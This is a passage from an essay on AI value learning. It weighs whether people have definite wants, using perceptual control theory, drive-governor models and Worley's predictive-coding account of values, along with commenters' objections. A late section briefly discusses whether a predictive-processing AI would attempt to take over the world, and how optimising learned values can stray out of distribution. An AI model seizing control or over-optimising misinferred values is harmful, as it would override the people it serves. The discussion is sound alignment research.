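She then asked how much trouble this causes, and her argument here is convincing. If wants vary over time, an AI system can go by what the person wants now. People may have several models of their own wants, but some are better than others, and the brain must weigh them against each other somehow, so researchers could study how it does so. The models are fallible, but people already manage with them, and an AI system only has to do better than people would without its help. The difficulty she considered serious was that models of wanting stop applying outside a limited range of situations. Her answers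 don't require a unique list of wants, but they don't provide one either, because she thought people would need to form moral opinions about the brain's weighing procedure once they understood it.

In a later essay, *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor writes that if humans don't really have values, then they don't really value alignment and can't be seriously trying to align AI with human values, so they would have to rethink what problem they are trying to solve. She then assumes that the human brain is well modelled as containing one or more approximate maximisers of expected utility. If that is true, wants have a definite place in the brain, and Steiner's argument is much weaker. But she presents this as an assumption, and "one or more" allows for several sets of wants in one person.

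Her other main objection was that a control-theory model of people couldn't predict the invention of control theory, because people who only responded to stimuli would never write a book about it. She thought any model rich enough to predict its own invention would have to treat at least some people as agents.

This objection only partly applies to Steiner's post, which doesn't claim that people are control systems. A thermostat also does more than respond to stimuli, since what it does changes what it senses next. But the objection still applies to anyone who takes the thermostat comparison literally. Steiner asked about a model that tracks every particle in a person's body and so would predict the writing of the book without using the concept of wants. Taylor accepted this, given enough computing power, but said that no human could use physics to predict that people would invent physics.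 In practice, a human predictor needs some concept of agency, though she added that an AI system might not.

She then asked whether someone who thought of people as complicated thermostats, perhaps following a flowchart, could predict that one of them would write a post comparing people to thermostats. Steiner wasn't sure, because a complicated enough flowchart could do whatever a neural network does. He also suggested a model with several psychological parts that together play the role of "wants" in an agent model. The parts might support each other in one context and conflict in another. In the kitchen, for example, a liking for salt, a habit of snacking at four and a worry about weight could together produce both the snacking and the sentence "I want to eat better", although no single part represents wanting to eat better. If a model like this worked well, we wouldn't need a component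 for wants to explain the data. Steiner didn't claim to have such a model, so the counterexample remains hypothetical.

Taylor replied with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Someone who thinks Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen player, without being able to predict any of his moves. Someone who simulated the parts of Kasparov's mind instead would have to be as good at chess as he is to make the same prediction. Taylor admitted that statistics on his past games would also allow the prediction, but then it wouldn't come from the mechanical model alone.

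This is a strong argument that people can't do without the intentional stance, but a weaker one that the stance finds the correct wants. Kasparov might want to win, to protect his reputation or to play beautiful chess, and an observer who assumed any of the three would predict that he will beat a stranger. The rules of chess also define winning, so the observer knows the goal in advance, which is not true of most of Kasparov's life. And the method works equally well on things that have no utility function in Alexander's sense. He says he predicts the computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV* by assuming that it wants to win, and so he doesn't leave a border city undefended, although he regards the program as executing behaviour just like his robot.

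### The train lines

Even if several descriptions of a person's wants fit equally well, Steiner thinks that picking any one of them is risky. At the end of his post, he accepts that any story about human desires risks failing when a powerful system searches a vast range of possible environments for the best one. For the explanation, he cites another of Alexander's essays, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018).

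The essay starts by noting that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so for most purposes we can call them strong. But the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness are correlated in the same way, and they also differ at the top. Scandinavian countries score highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

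Two people can use the same word for years without noticing that they mean different things by it. Suppose that Finland scores 8 for how people rate their lives and 5 for positive emotion, Costa Rica scores 6 and 8, and North Korea scores 2 and 2. One person's idea of happiness gives three quarters of the weight to life ratings, so she gets 7.25 for Finland and 6.5 for Costa Rica. Another person gives three quarters of the weight to positive emotion and gets 5.75 for Finland and 7.5 for Costa Rica. Both give North Korea 2, so they agree that it is less happy than the other two countries and disagree only about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

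Readers of the essay discussed whether statistics could settle the matter. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the single combination of measures that captures the most variation in the data. But one reader pointed out that someone who thinks only positive emotion matters has no reason to accept that combination as the meaning of happiness.

Alexander decided that even this picture understated how far moral systems diverge. A person with a very strong grip still has fairly strong arms, whereas filling the universe with nervous tissue in a state of euphoria might be the best outcome for one kind of utilitarian and an abomination to a religious believer. So he replaced the correlation with a map of the trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to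 Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Everyday morality is like the shared stretch, because under almost every moral system people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. People formed their moral judgement in these everyday cases, so it doesn't show which system they are following.

A single person's intuitions can also conflict. Alexander says that his own amount to following the Red Line and the Green Line at once. That works as far as West Oakland, where the lines split, and after that every destination feels wrong to him.

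Steiner used the map again in his exchange with Taylor. Once the lines diverge, he wrote, it doesn't help to ask which train we Really Wanted, and the question may distract people from solutions that will be contingent and sometimes messy. He imagined her replying that we will eventually board one of the trains, and that this will settle which one we wanted. He answered that "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" doesn't help someone who is still trying to choose.

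An AI system that optimises for a learned description of people's wants is likely to leave the range of situations in which different descriptions agree. One commenter on Steiner's post compared this to distributional shift, where a system meets situations unlike those it learned from. The commenter argued that if a model of human values is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, the situation it scores highest will probably be an unfamiliar one. For example, "wants tasty food" and "wants nourishing food" both rank ripe fruit above bark, and the choice between them hardly matters in an environment that contains only fruit, bark and roots. But a company that searches thousands of recipes for the tastiest one may well end up with something like Doritos, which are tasty but not nourishing.

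The map and the thermostat support different parts of Steiner's case. Even if Steiner were wrong about the thermostat, and there were a hidden fact about which line a person really wanted, watching her travel between Balboa Park and West Oakland wouldn't reveal it, so a value learner would face the same danger. Alexander limits his version to people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. He says that people who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what we think can just do what is ethical. That doesn't help much with Steiner's problem, because a fact about what is right would not tell an AI system what a particular person wants.

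## The view that people are hierarchies of control systems

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, thought that people work like a great many thermostats connected together. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) traces his theory, perceptual control theory (PCT), to the feedback devices he worked on during and after the Second World War. The cybernetics movement was already using feedback to explain the behaviour of living things, but Powers thought the idea had to be applied differently. He published a first version of the theory with two colleagues in 1960 and a book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, in 1973.

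The main claim of perceptual control theory (PCT) is that people act to keep what they perceive near certain targets, varying their actions as needed. Mansell and Carey give the example of someone in bright light, who may narrow her pupils, turn her head, step into the shade or put on sunglasses. These movements have little in common except that they all keep the light reaching her eyes at a comfortable level. According to PCT, a psychologist who wants to understand her should study the light level rather than the movements.

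Powers thought psychologists had misread engineers' diagrams of control systems. The diagrams have an arrow marked "input" on one side and one marked "output" on the other, which looks like a stimulus leading to a response. But Powers (1993) points out in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* that the input is the set point, which the machine's user chooses. An animal has no user, so its set points have to come from inside it.

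### One loop in numbers

Suppose a woman works in a shed and keeps it warm by turning an electric heater up and down by hand. Let *d* be the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius, which is also what the shed would be without heating. This is the disturbance. Let *o* be her output, the number of degrees that the heater adds. The temperature she perceives is then

*p* = *o* + *d*.

She compares this with her set point *r* and turns the heater up in proportion to the difference:

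*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*).

*G* is the gain, which measures how strongly she acts for a given error. Putting the second equation into the first gives *p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

Suppose her set point is 20 degrees and her gain is 50. When it is 5 degrees outside, the shed settles at 1005/51, or about 19.7 degrees, and the heater adds 14.7. When it is 15 degrees outside, the shed settles at 19.9 and the heater adds 4.9. Her output is three times as large on the cold day, but the temperature she perceives differs by only about 0.2 degrees. With a gain of 4, the shed would be at 17 degrees on the cold day and 19 on the mild one.

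In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2022) derive a more general version, with separate constants for the sensor, the output and the environment, and call it the most important equation in the theory. If the gain is zero, the disturbance alone determines the perception. As the gain grows without limit, the perception approaches the set point and the effect of disturbances approaches zero. The equation describes where a loop settles when conditions are steady or change slowly, but not how it gets there.

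Someone who recorded only the weather and the heater would find that each extra degree of cold brings almost exactly one extra degree of heating. This relationship reveals very little about her, because it would look nearly the same if her gain were 100 instead of 50. If the heater wore out, so that each notch on its dial warmed the shed half as much, she would turn the dial nearly twice as far, although nothing about her had changed. An observer who concluded that cold is a stimulus and heating her response would be under what Powers and colleagues call the behavioural illusion, in which what looks like a fact about the organism is mostly a fact about its environment. The records do reveal her set point, which is the outdoor temperature at which she switches the heater off.

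They also describe a demonstration in which a participant uses a mouse to move a white dot around a red square. The program distorts the mouse's movements so that the participant has to move their hand in an almost perfect circle to keep the dot on the square. Participants don't notice this, and even after they learn about it, they still feel that they were moving the mouse in a square. This is good evidence that people monitor the result they perceive rather than the movement that produces it. It is weaker evidence that they do so with a comparator and a set point, since an agent that chose its movements for their visible results would also move its hand in a circle.

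The loop in the shed doesn't predict anything. Mansell and Carey describe a simulation by the psychologist Richard Marken in which a baseball fielder gets to the right place for a catch by controlling two perceptions: how far to one side the ball's image lies on the retina, and how fast the image moves. The simulated fielder has no model of how balls fly. Other theories of the brain give prediction a larger role. According to one of them, active inference, the brain acts to make its predictions about its senses come true. A comparison quoted in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) says that action in that theory has an anticipatory component that PCT lacks. Mansell and Carey find room for planning in Powers's design, because each control unit stores past perceptions and can replay them in "imagination mode" as though they were happening. But Mansell and Carey accept that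 simulating the future is not what the architecture is fundamentally for.

### Loops that set the targets of other loops

The equations don't explain why the woman in the shed wants 20 degrees. Powers's answer is that another loop sets the target.

Powers came to this idea through reflexes. A spinal reflex such as the knee jerk resists changes in a muscle, so it should also resist the brain's attempts to move the leg. Powers and colleagues think the brain changes the reflex's set point, and the reflex itself then moves the leg to the new position. This is simpler than the alternative, that the brain might have a special system for turning reflexes off and on again. They apply the same principle at every level. A higher loop acts by setting how much of their own perceptions the loops below it should produce, and only the lowest loops pull on muscles. *The Construction of Reality in an AI*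 (2023) quotes Powers's summary, "control by means of adjusting reference signals for lower-order systems".

The resident who turns up her heating at six does this with a machine. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that a person can control her body temperature by changing the set point of her house's thermostat.

In *Book Review*, his 2017 Slate Star Codex review of Powers's book, Scott Alexander gives an example from driving. He keeps a steady distance from the car in front by speeding up and slowing down slightly, without thinking about it. On icy roads he keeps a larger distance. One could say that a higher loop, which controls the risk of an accident, has given the distance loop a new set point. The distance loop in turn sets targets for the loops that tense the muscles in his foot.

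This arrangement reduces how much the higher loops have to compute. Vaniver's 2015 LessWrong review of the same book gives the example of flexing a wrist. The higher loop sends a new set point to the wrist loop, which adjusts the muscles, so the higher loop doesn't have to calculate a command for each muscle in the forearm. A commenter contrasted this with a well-known robot design in which the code for avoiding obstacles suspends the code for walking and controls the legs directly. In Powers's hierarchy, the obstacle loop would only change the direction in which the robot is trying to go, and the walking loops would keep running as before. The same obstacle loop could therefore work on a robot with legs or wheels.

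*The Construction of Reality in an AI* lists nine levels. The lowest is intensity, such as the tension in a muscle. The levels above it are, in order, sensation, configuration (such as the position of an arm), transition, sequence, relationship, program, principle and system concept. The distance between two cars is a relationship, driving is a program, honesty is a principle, and a person's idea of herself or of her religion is a system concept. Powers and colleagues describe the highest levels as tentative.

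*The Take Control Course*, which sets out the reasoning behind a group therapy based on PCT, traces one goal down the hierarchy. "Being successful" sets the goal of meeting deadlines at work, which sets the goal of staying late. The paper cites brain imaging and computer models as evidence that complex actions are organised hierarchically. It also notes that the idea that each level's output is the set point of the level below is unique to PCT. So the evidence supports hierarchy in general more than it supports Powers's version.

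Alexander finds the lower levels the most convincing. He thinks it is mainstream that a control system in the spinal cord regulates muscle tension. He also likes Powers's explanation of tremors. A thermostat that switches on at 65 degrees and off at 70 makes a room's temperature go up and down, and a faulty control loop in the body might oscillate in the same way. Powers attributes tremors of about ten cycles a second to the lowest level, tremors of about three a second, as in Parkinson's disease, to the second, and slower over- and undershooting to the third. Alexander objects that Parkinson's disease usually comes from damage to a different part of the brain from where Powers put the second level. He is much more sceptical about the higher levels, which match the anatomy less well, and he can't see what it means to control "communism" in the way that he can for the distance to a car.

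The hierarchy changes what the control view predicts about the resident whose electricity price triples. Besides the loop that controls the temperature, she may have one that controls how much she spends, and when the bill arrives, this second loop could lower the target temperature. How far the target drops depends on the strength of both loops, which somebody would have to measure.

### When two loops want different things

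Two loops can act on the same quantity with different set points. For example, two people might share the shed when it is 5 degrees outside. One has a heater and wants 22 degrees, the other has an air conditioner and wants 18, and both have a gain of 50. The shed settles at (50 × 22 + 50 × 18 + 5) / 101, which is 19.9 degrees. To hold it there, the heater adds 107 degrees' worth of heat and the air conditioner removes 93. One person who wanted 20 degrees would have needed less than 15 degrees of heating for almost the same result. Giving both of them more gain increases the waste, since each pushes harder against the other. A visitor who looked only at the thermometer might think they had agreed on 20 degrees, which is neither person's target.

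Powers thought control systems can also conflict within a person. In Mansell and Carey's example, a child wants to stay close to safety but also wants to explore, so one goal draws her toward her parents and the other draws her away. Neither loop can resolve the conflict, because a higher system provides their set points. The higher system has to change how it sets them. Powers called this reorganisation, and thought it works by trial and error, altering the higher system until control returns. The child may then find a balance between safety and exploring.

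Powers explained much psychological distress as unresolved conflict. In the therapy he developed, the method of levels, the therapist asks questions that direct the client's attention to the higher goals behind a conflict. Alexander interprets Powers as saying that conflict causes all neurosis and people's failures to do what they think best, and he isn't convinced. But the explanation does at least account for why people put great effort into both sides of a struggle with themselves, which is hard to explain with a single utility function.

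### Finding out what somebody is controlling

If PCT is right, finding out what someone is doing means finding out what she is keeping steady. Powers's method for this is the test for the controlled variable. An investigator guesses at a quantity, works out how some disturbance would change it if the person did nothing, applies the disturbance, and checks whether she opposes the change. Suppose someone props the shed door open, which should cool the shed by 5 degrees. If the temperature falls by only a tenth of a degree and she has turned up the heater, she is probably controlling the temperature. If it falls by the full 5 degrees, she isn't. The investigator also has to make sure that the person's actions are keeping the quantity steady, since something else could be.

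Powers and colleagues describe a program that carries out a version of the test. A red ball on a screen drifts from side to side, changes shape and tilts, and the three changes are nearly independent. The participant has one slider, which affects all three equally, and she chooses one of them to hold constant for a minute. The program then identifies which one she chose, almost always correctly. The slider's position correlates best with the two aspects she is ignoring. If she is holding the ball in the centre, her movements cancel its drift but also stretch and tilt it. An observer who assumed that people want whatever their actions visibly change would therefore get her goal wrong.

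The method doesn't require asking anyone what they want, so researchers have also looked for controlled quantities in animals. Mansell and Carey report that Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell filmed rats and cockroaches protecting their food from thieves and analysed the films frame by frame. The animals moved in varied ways but kept a minimum distance from the thief. *Living Control Systems* applies PCT to honey bees.

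Alexander doubts that the test works for abstract goals. If Lenin is controlling for communism and someone hides his pen and paper, he should make up for the lost pamphlets with some other communist activity. But if he becomes a rock star instead, a defender of the theory can say he was controlling for social status all along. Alexander concludes that claims about higher-level control systems can't be proved or falsified.

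This is too strong. The test has refuted the claim that Lenin controls for communism, and the new claim about status also makes predictions. No result can refute the general claim that he is controlling *something*, but the claim that he is maximising some utility function has the same weakness. The practical difficulty is more serious. The test requires calculating what would have happened if the person had done nothing, and nobody knows how to do that for a quantity like communism. Mansell and Carey say that this kind of research needs numerical measurements, and disturbances that the experimenter can set or quantify. They were using it to infer how far apart two people prefer to stand in conversation, and they left control of self-concept to future work.

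### Governors that vote

Slime Mold Time Mold start from the same loop in *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) but are less interested in how one loop controls another. They describe the mind as a set of drives side by side, each with its own control system, or "governor". They think different kinds of hunger probably have separate governors. Because all the governors share one body, there has to be some way to decide what it does next. Slime Mold Time Mold propose that the governors vote on actions and that a "selector", probably in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, carries out the winning action. They call the details speculation.

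Slime Mold Time Mold consider two rules for how many votes a governor gets. Its votes might depend on how large its error is now, or on how much it expects an action to change that error. Suppose someone with a thirst error of 8 and a hunger error of 5 can either eat a sandwich, which would remove all her hunger, or drink a last sip of water, which would reduce her thirst by 1. The sip wins by 8 votes to 5 under the first rule, but the sandwich wins by 5 votes to 1 under the second. They suggest the second rule because it explains why people don't touch electric fences. The pain governor has no error beforehand, but it predicts that touching the fence would cause one, so it votes against doing so.

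This adds prediction, which Powers's basic loop lacks, to each governor and brings the theory much closer to the agent model than its language suggests. If the selector adds up the predicted reductions in error and picks the action with the highest total, it chooses exactly as an agent would whose utility was the negative of the summed errors, at least when looking one step ahead.

Slime Mold Time Mold reject the idea that the mind represents value at all. They imagine a mouse in a cage with a red lever that raises the temperature and a blue lever that lowers it. If the mouse learned a fixed value for each lever, it would keep pressing the blue one when hot until it was too cold, and end up thinking that neither lever was any good. It would do better to learn what each lever does to its temperature, because a governor against heat and a governor against cold could then use the same knowledge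 in opposite ways. This is a good argument against attaching values to levers, but the agent model attaches utility to outcomes. An agent that valued being at the right temperature would also press the blue lever only when hot. Slime Mold Time Mold consider a mouse that learns separate values for separate situations, but object that it would need thousands of them and couldn't generalise. That objection applies to a mouse that memorises a table of values, but not to one that predicts what the levers do.

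Other parts of the proposal fit the agent model less easily. A "gate" blocks votes below a threshold, so people don't leave the house whenever they are slightly lonely. The winning action also needs a clear margin. If drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person stands there and misses the bus. Plans that no governor supports, such as writing a term paper, depend on an "executive function" with few votes of its own. The authors suspect this may be only shame and the desire for status. Curiosity doesn't fit the scheme well, because satisfying it often makes it stronger. They suggest it votes for whichever action the governors find hardest to predict.

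The scheme also includes a theory of personality, in which people differ in the settings of their governors. Alice has a normal set point for sugar but an unusually strong sugar governor, so she always eats her sweets first but eats no more sugar over a month than anyone else. Bob's governor has normal strength and a high set point, so he doesn't put sweets first but eats more of them in the long run. Governors can also differ in gain, so two people may both let their flats get dirty before they react, but one then cleans everything at once while the other does a little at a time. Slime Mold Time Mold think that most differences between people lie in the strength of their governors rather than their set points, because the set points scientists have measured, such as body temperature, are much the same in everyone.

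Control systems with very different settings can produce the same behaviour. Someone might be paranoid because she perceives too much danger, because she tolerates too little, because she overreacts to small amounts of it, or because her fear has too much influence on what she does. An observer who saw only the paranoia couldn't tell which of these caused it.

The psychologist who writes the blog Experimental History, a friend of the authors, admires the series but expects it to be mostly wrong. He values it for proposing parts and rules that others can check. For example, to find the drives behind a game like *Candy Crush*, one could stop people playing and see what they do instead, remove features until they lose interest, or give them as much of one feature as they like and see whether they still want the game. He would eventually like someone to program a simulated person with these governors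 and see whether it behaves like a human being.

### Whether naming the set points explains anything

PCT reached LessWrong long before this series. Richard Kennaway wrote posts about control theory there in 2009, and insisted in the comments that humans *are* control systems, not merely like them. In a 2010 discussion of utility functions, another advocate wrote that people don't maximise anything, but mostly act to keep the perceptions that matter to them within their own tolerances. A defender of utility asked what such a person does when several options would keep everything within tolerance, and what she does when none would. Slime Mold Time Mold's selector gives possible answers. In the first case she does nothing, because no action gets past the gate, and in the second she does whatever gets the most votes.

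A commenter replying to Kennaway raised the strongest objection. He argued that a good theory should describe human behaviour more briefly than a list of everything people do. Saying that someone acts to bring a perception to its set point doesn't shorten the description unless one can also say what the perception is and how her brain computes it, and working that out is all the difficult work. He asked which set point he was tracking when he looked for a partner or went to work in the morning, and how he would know he had reached it.

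Kennaway answered that the set point in the first case was having a partner, and that nobody could yet give the details down to the nerve impulses. He said that Newton's mechanics doesn't provide the solution to the problem of many bodies attracting one another either. The commenter replied that Newton's laws do let one calculate the paths of any given set of bodies, whereas "having a partner" only renamed the problem. Another advocate said that one can find out what a person is controlling by using the test for the controlled variable. A man may go to work to be responsible, to be on time or to avoid being shouted at, and disturbing each of these in turn should show which of them he defends.

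For simple quantities, the objection fails. A year of heater settings in the shed is a long list, but anyone with the weather records can reproduce it from two numbers, the set point and the gain. That makes it a real pattern by Dennett's test. Kennaway said that a few numbers also describe a person's performance in laboratory control tasks, and that these numbers stay much the same for years. LessWrong's reference page on PCT gives a less favorable account of the evidence, and links to critics who think that one set of results came more from fitting parameters than from the theory. The page also says that PCT hardly narrows down what a mind could be like.

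The objection succeeds for partners and jobs, but it applies to the agent model as well. A utility function that gives a high number to having a partner doesn't specify what counts as a partner or how anyone recognises one. Both models also save the observer the same kind of work. Someone who saw Mrs Gardner's husband as a control system whose goal is to have wine at dinner would predict that he arrives with a bottle as easily as Dennett's listener does, even if the nearest shop was shut.

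The agent model does better at predicting *how* people reach a goal in circumstances they haven't met before. Suppose a train strike begins on Monday. Both models predict that the commuter will try to get to work. The agent model adds that she will pick the best way she knows, so if the bus takes two hours and she believes her neighbour would lend her a bicycle, she will probably borrow it. A loop that compares being at work with not being at work produces an error signal, but that signal doesn't specify borrowing a bicycle. In Powers's theory, the idea could come from trial-and-error reorganisation or from imagination mode. Reorganisation might try many useless things first. Imagination mode could find the idea sooner, but only if it can work out what would happen after a request she has never made.

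## Set points as an account of human values

If people consist of control loops, their values may be part of those loops. G Gordon Worley III, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, has proposed an account of values based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and passes on the errors. He treats the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which works to keep its prediction error small. A system sends a positive signal when its error is small, a negative one when its error is large, and a neutral one when it has too little information to tell. In his view, people use "good" and "bad" to describe what these signals feel like as they move up the hierarchy.

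Worley thinks this would explain why familiar things feel good (they are easy to predict), why people feel a loss when those things change, and why people who are hard to predict seem creepy. It would also explain mixed feelings. A woman who leaves home for a job abroad may be glad and sad at once because some of her control systems send positive signals while others send negative ones. Worley admits that explanations like these can turn into just-so stories, and that he can't test for himself whether the brain contains such systems.

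This account is attractive for value learning because a system could examine a person's brain instead of inferring her values from her behaviour. If Worley is right, a good enough brain scan would show which of the resident's errors was large when she turned up her heating at six. He says that mistakes could then come only from measuring her neurons. He cares about this because a very capable AI system would optimise hard for whatever values it had inferred, which would magnify even small mistakes. He accepts that every method needs some assumption about what counts as a value, but he would rather base that assumption on something physical.

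In a later post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley shifted the emphasis to valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience. He draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who collects evidence that a single brain network handles all valence. Tylenol, for example, dulls physical pain, grief and pleasure. Carruthers thinks valence represents how good or bad things are, while Worley thinks the brain constructs values from valence. In his model, each control system assigns a number to every perceived state of the world, an aggregation function combines each state's numbers into one, and the person prefers states with higher combined numbers.

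This model ends by ranking states numerically, which the agent model assumes from the start. Worley changes where an AI system would look for the numbers, but the system would also need the aggregation function that combines the signals. Suppose a woman at a party gets +3 for staying from her loop for company and −2 from her loop for sleep, while going home gets 0 from both. A plain sum favours staying, by 1 to 0. If her brain counts sleep double, staying scores −1 and she goes home. To find out which rule her brain uses, researchers would have to trace its wiring or watch what she does, and watching her would require some of the inference that Worley hoped to avoid.

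### Demski's objections

Alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to Worley's first version in the comments. He agreed that one can always describe values, at least approximately, as minimising prediction error, but said this requires choosing predictions that fit the values.

In the earlier snack example, the woman who valued crisps one point above an apple chose the crisps 73% of the time and the apple 27%. Suppose we call these probabilities her "predictions" of what she will eat, and measure her error by minus the natural logarithm of the probability, a standard measure of surprise. The surprise is then 1.31 for the apple and 0.31 for the crisps. The difference of 1 equals the difference in utility, so minimising surprise and maximising utility lead to the same choice. The same method works for someone who prefers apples, or who wants to be miserable. The "predictions" contain everything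 specific to her values, and the claim that she minimises error adds nothing to them.

Demski took Worley to mean something less trivial, that prediction error helps to predict what people value. He thought it would be a poor predictor. Reinforcement learning programs often do better when their designers reward them for entering states they can't predict, because this makes them explore. Evolution may have done the same for animals, and Demski doubted that it would have done the exact opposite. Another commenter pointed out that children and creative work are unpredictable and good, while solitary confinement is predictable and bad, and asked what would falsify the theory if these cases didn't.

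Worley answered that one control system might monitor the errors of the others. If it received fewer bad signals than expected, it would send one of its own, which the person would feel as restlessness. Demski replied that the rest of the brain would outweigh this monitoring system. If ten systems each push with a strength of 1 towards a quiet evening, the monitoring system has to push with a strength of more than 10 before the person goes anywhere new. Worley said elsewhere in the exchange that some systems have much more influence than others. He could say the same here, but then the monitoring system's strength is another number chosen to fit the person's behaviour.

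Demski himself suggested that people enjoy getting better at predicting things. Television static is unpredictable, but nobody watches it, because there is nothing to learn from it. Music keeps setting up expectations and breaking them, often with a deeper pattern behind the exceptions. He presented this as one part of what people value, not as a general theory.

He also questioned the evidence that had made the theory look plausible. Someone who knows her way around will go back to the restaurants and dishes she likes. She seems to value familiarity, but a competent agent with almost any goals would behave in a similar way. Worley's explanation of surprise doesn't answer this objection, though he thought it mostly did, because the objection is about what an observer can conclude. Her visits to familiar restaurants are weak evidence that she loves predictability if wanting good noodles would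 lead to the same visits.

People also distinguish wanting from predicting, and Demski thought a theory that merges the two should explain why. Suppose Alice says, "The house will be ready by Friday." Bob can book the removal van if this is a prediction, but if it is a hope, he should expect that the house may still need work. Someone who predicts an outcome plans as though it will happen, while someone who wants it pays attention to ways it might not. Worley said he had no answer that satisfied him, but suggested that goals produce signals that lead to action, whereas beliefs stay internal. Demski pointed out that every action depends on both, and that a person can hold a nearly impossible goal for years without acting on it.

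### From predictions to set points

In Worley's account, evolution has fixed some "predictions" so that they never change. He needed these to explain why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising would happen. Demski asked how a fixed prediction could make anybody act. A weather forecaster who always predicts sunshine is just wrong on rainy days. A system that learns to predict uses its errors to improve later predictions, and nothing in the account so far makes it change the world to match its earlier ones. Demski thought that another part of the brain would have to learn, by trial and error, which actions reduce the error in the fixed predictions.

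Another commenter thought the word "prediction" caused much of the trouble. A model in someone's head is a prediction if she adjusts it to fit reality, but an intention if she adjusts reality to fit it. A fixed "prediction" of 20 degrees that makes her turn up the heater is therefore an intention, or in control theory, a set point. Worley was happy to talk in terms of set points, and told Demski that it increasingly looked as though he meant "just generic homeostatic control systems", which hold some quantity steady. But *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) still gives valence, "as modeled by minimization of prediction error", as his best guess about values. In that agenda, values are whatever goes into a decision, and preferences are regularities in the resulting actions.

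The concession makes the theory more believable but much less informative. When every loop was supposed to control prediction error, the theory specified what people care about and could be tested against cases like surprises and solitary confinement, but a generic control system can control anything. The same commenter found it plausible that people are stacks of control systems, but expected separate ones for blood sugar, social contact and variety, with prediction as one job among several. On that view, the theory no longer implies that familiar things feel good, and it faces the objection put to Kennaway that the hard part is finding out which quantities the loops control.

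Worley's evidence from experience has a similar limit. He was impressed by a Buddhist teaching that every sensation comes with a positive, negative or neutral feeling, and his own meditation seemed to confirm it. Demski agreed that this fits a hierarchy of thermostats. But people can report only what reaches the top of such a hierarchy, so their reports don't show that each low-level loop has a feeling attached. Worley agreed that brain imaging would have to settle the question.

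### What the signals are about

Even a complete measurement of a person's error signals would not show what those signals refer to. An AI system that knew only a thermostat's error signal would have no basis for choosing to run the furnace rather than hold a candle beside the sensor, since either would eliminate the error.

One commenter raised the human version of this problem with Worley. People want things to happen in the world, and they mostly don't want a machine to adjust their brains directly, so the AI system would have to learn when a good signal is evidence that things are going well. Heroin, for example, produces a very good signal in the wrong circumstances. Deciding which circumstances are right takes value judgements, which the system would probably have to learn from behaviour. The commenter also worried about preferences about what to desire or how large future populations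 should be. Learning from behaviour treats these preferences the same way as a taste for good food, while a theory based on brain structure might handle the taste for food well and these preferences badly.

Worley answered that a brain has to compute all of these concerns somewhere, so a theory grounded in the brain leaves nothing out. This is true, but it doesn't provide a way to extract the concerns in a form that a planning system could use. When the commenter asked for a scheme, Worley said he didn't have one yet. He wanted to understand values first so that people could check a method before running it, since it is dangerous to test a method by watching what a powerful AI system does with it.

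The same dispute came up again in the comments on *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. A commenter argued that valence trains people but they don't optimise for it, and what they learn can go against it, as when someone refuses a drug that would feel wonderful. Somebody raised on "super-heroin" would probably want more of it. Worley replied that knowing the underlying mechanism would at least allow smaller assumptions than watching people from outside. He is probably right about the heating dial, where a scan might show whether someone is cold or likes warm rooms. A scan would help less with the drug, because the totals favour refusing before the first dose and may favour taking more afterwards. Worley himself says that his model describes a person's values at one moment and doesn't identify their best or lasting ones.

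A more recent academic proposal, Sennesh and Ramstead's *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (2025), retains the link to the outside world. They recast goals and values as "affective taxis". Taxis is the biological term for movement towards or away from something, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. They draw on neuroscience and evolutionary biology to explain how valence arose.

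### Would a brain-like design make AI safe?

The philosopher William Ratoff argued that an AI system built on predictive processing, the family of theories that includes predictive coding, would be largely safe. Such a system learns and acts by minimising prediction error. He reasoned that if it learned from records of human behaviour, which is mostly moral and includes no successful attempts to take over the world, it would find such an attempt very improbable and so would not make one. He also expected the first very capable systems to use this design, because the brain appears to.

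The AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees that a system which only matches its behaviour to the human record would probably be safe, but he calls it "useless" because it would act like an average person, and there are already plenty of those. "Useless" is too strong, since a cheap imitation of a competent bookkeeper would find buyers. He mainly argues that people want very capable AI systems for things no human can do, and that they won't stop at imitation.

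The design offers no protection once they go further. According to predictive processing, a system reduces errors, but the theory doesn't specify what is being compared with what. A system that reduces the difference between what it senses and what it expected to sense imitates its data. If it instead reduces the difference between the actual world and a desired one, its designer can choose any desired world. Millidge notes that engineers build controllers in the second way, writing the goal as a probability distribution over states of the world, and that this distribution plays the same role as a utility function. The calculation with the apple and the crisps was a small example. His criticism also applies to Worley's theory of people, because knowing that somebody reduces errors doesn't tell us which world she is steering towards.

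### Happiness as corrected error

Worley usually calls a state good when the error is small, whereas Slime Mold Time Mold connect happiness with error that is falling. In their example, someone finishes a long hike in the February cold and walks into a lodge with a fire, dry socks and a feast, and several large errors disappear together. Large, fast corrections produce the most happiness, which is why it is better to drink a glass of iced water all at once on a hot day than to sip it over an hour.

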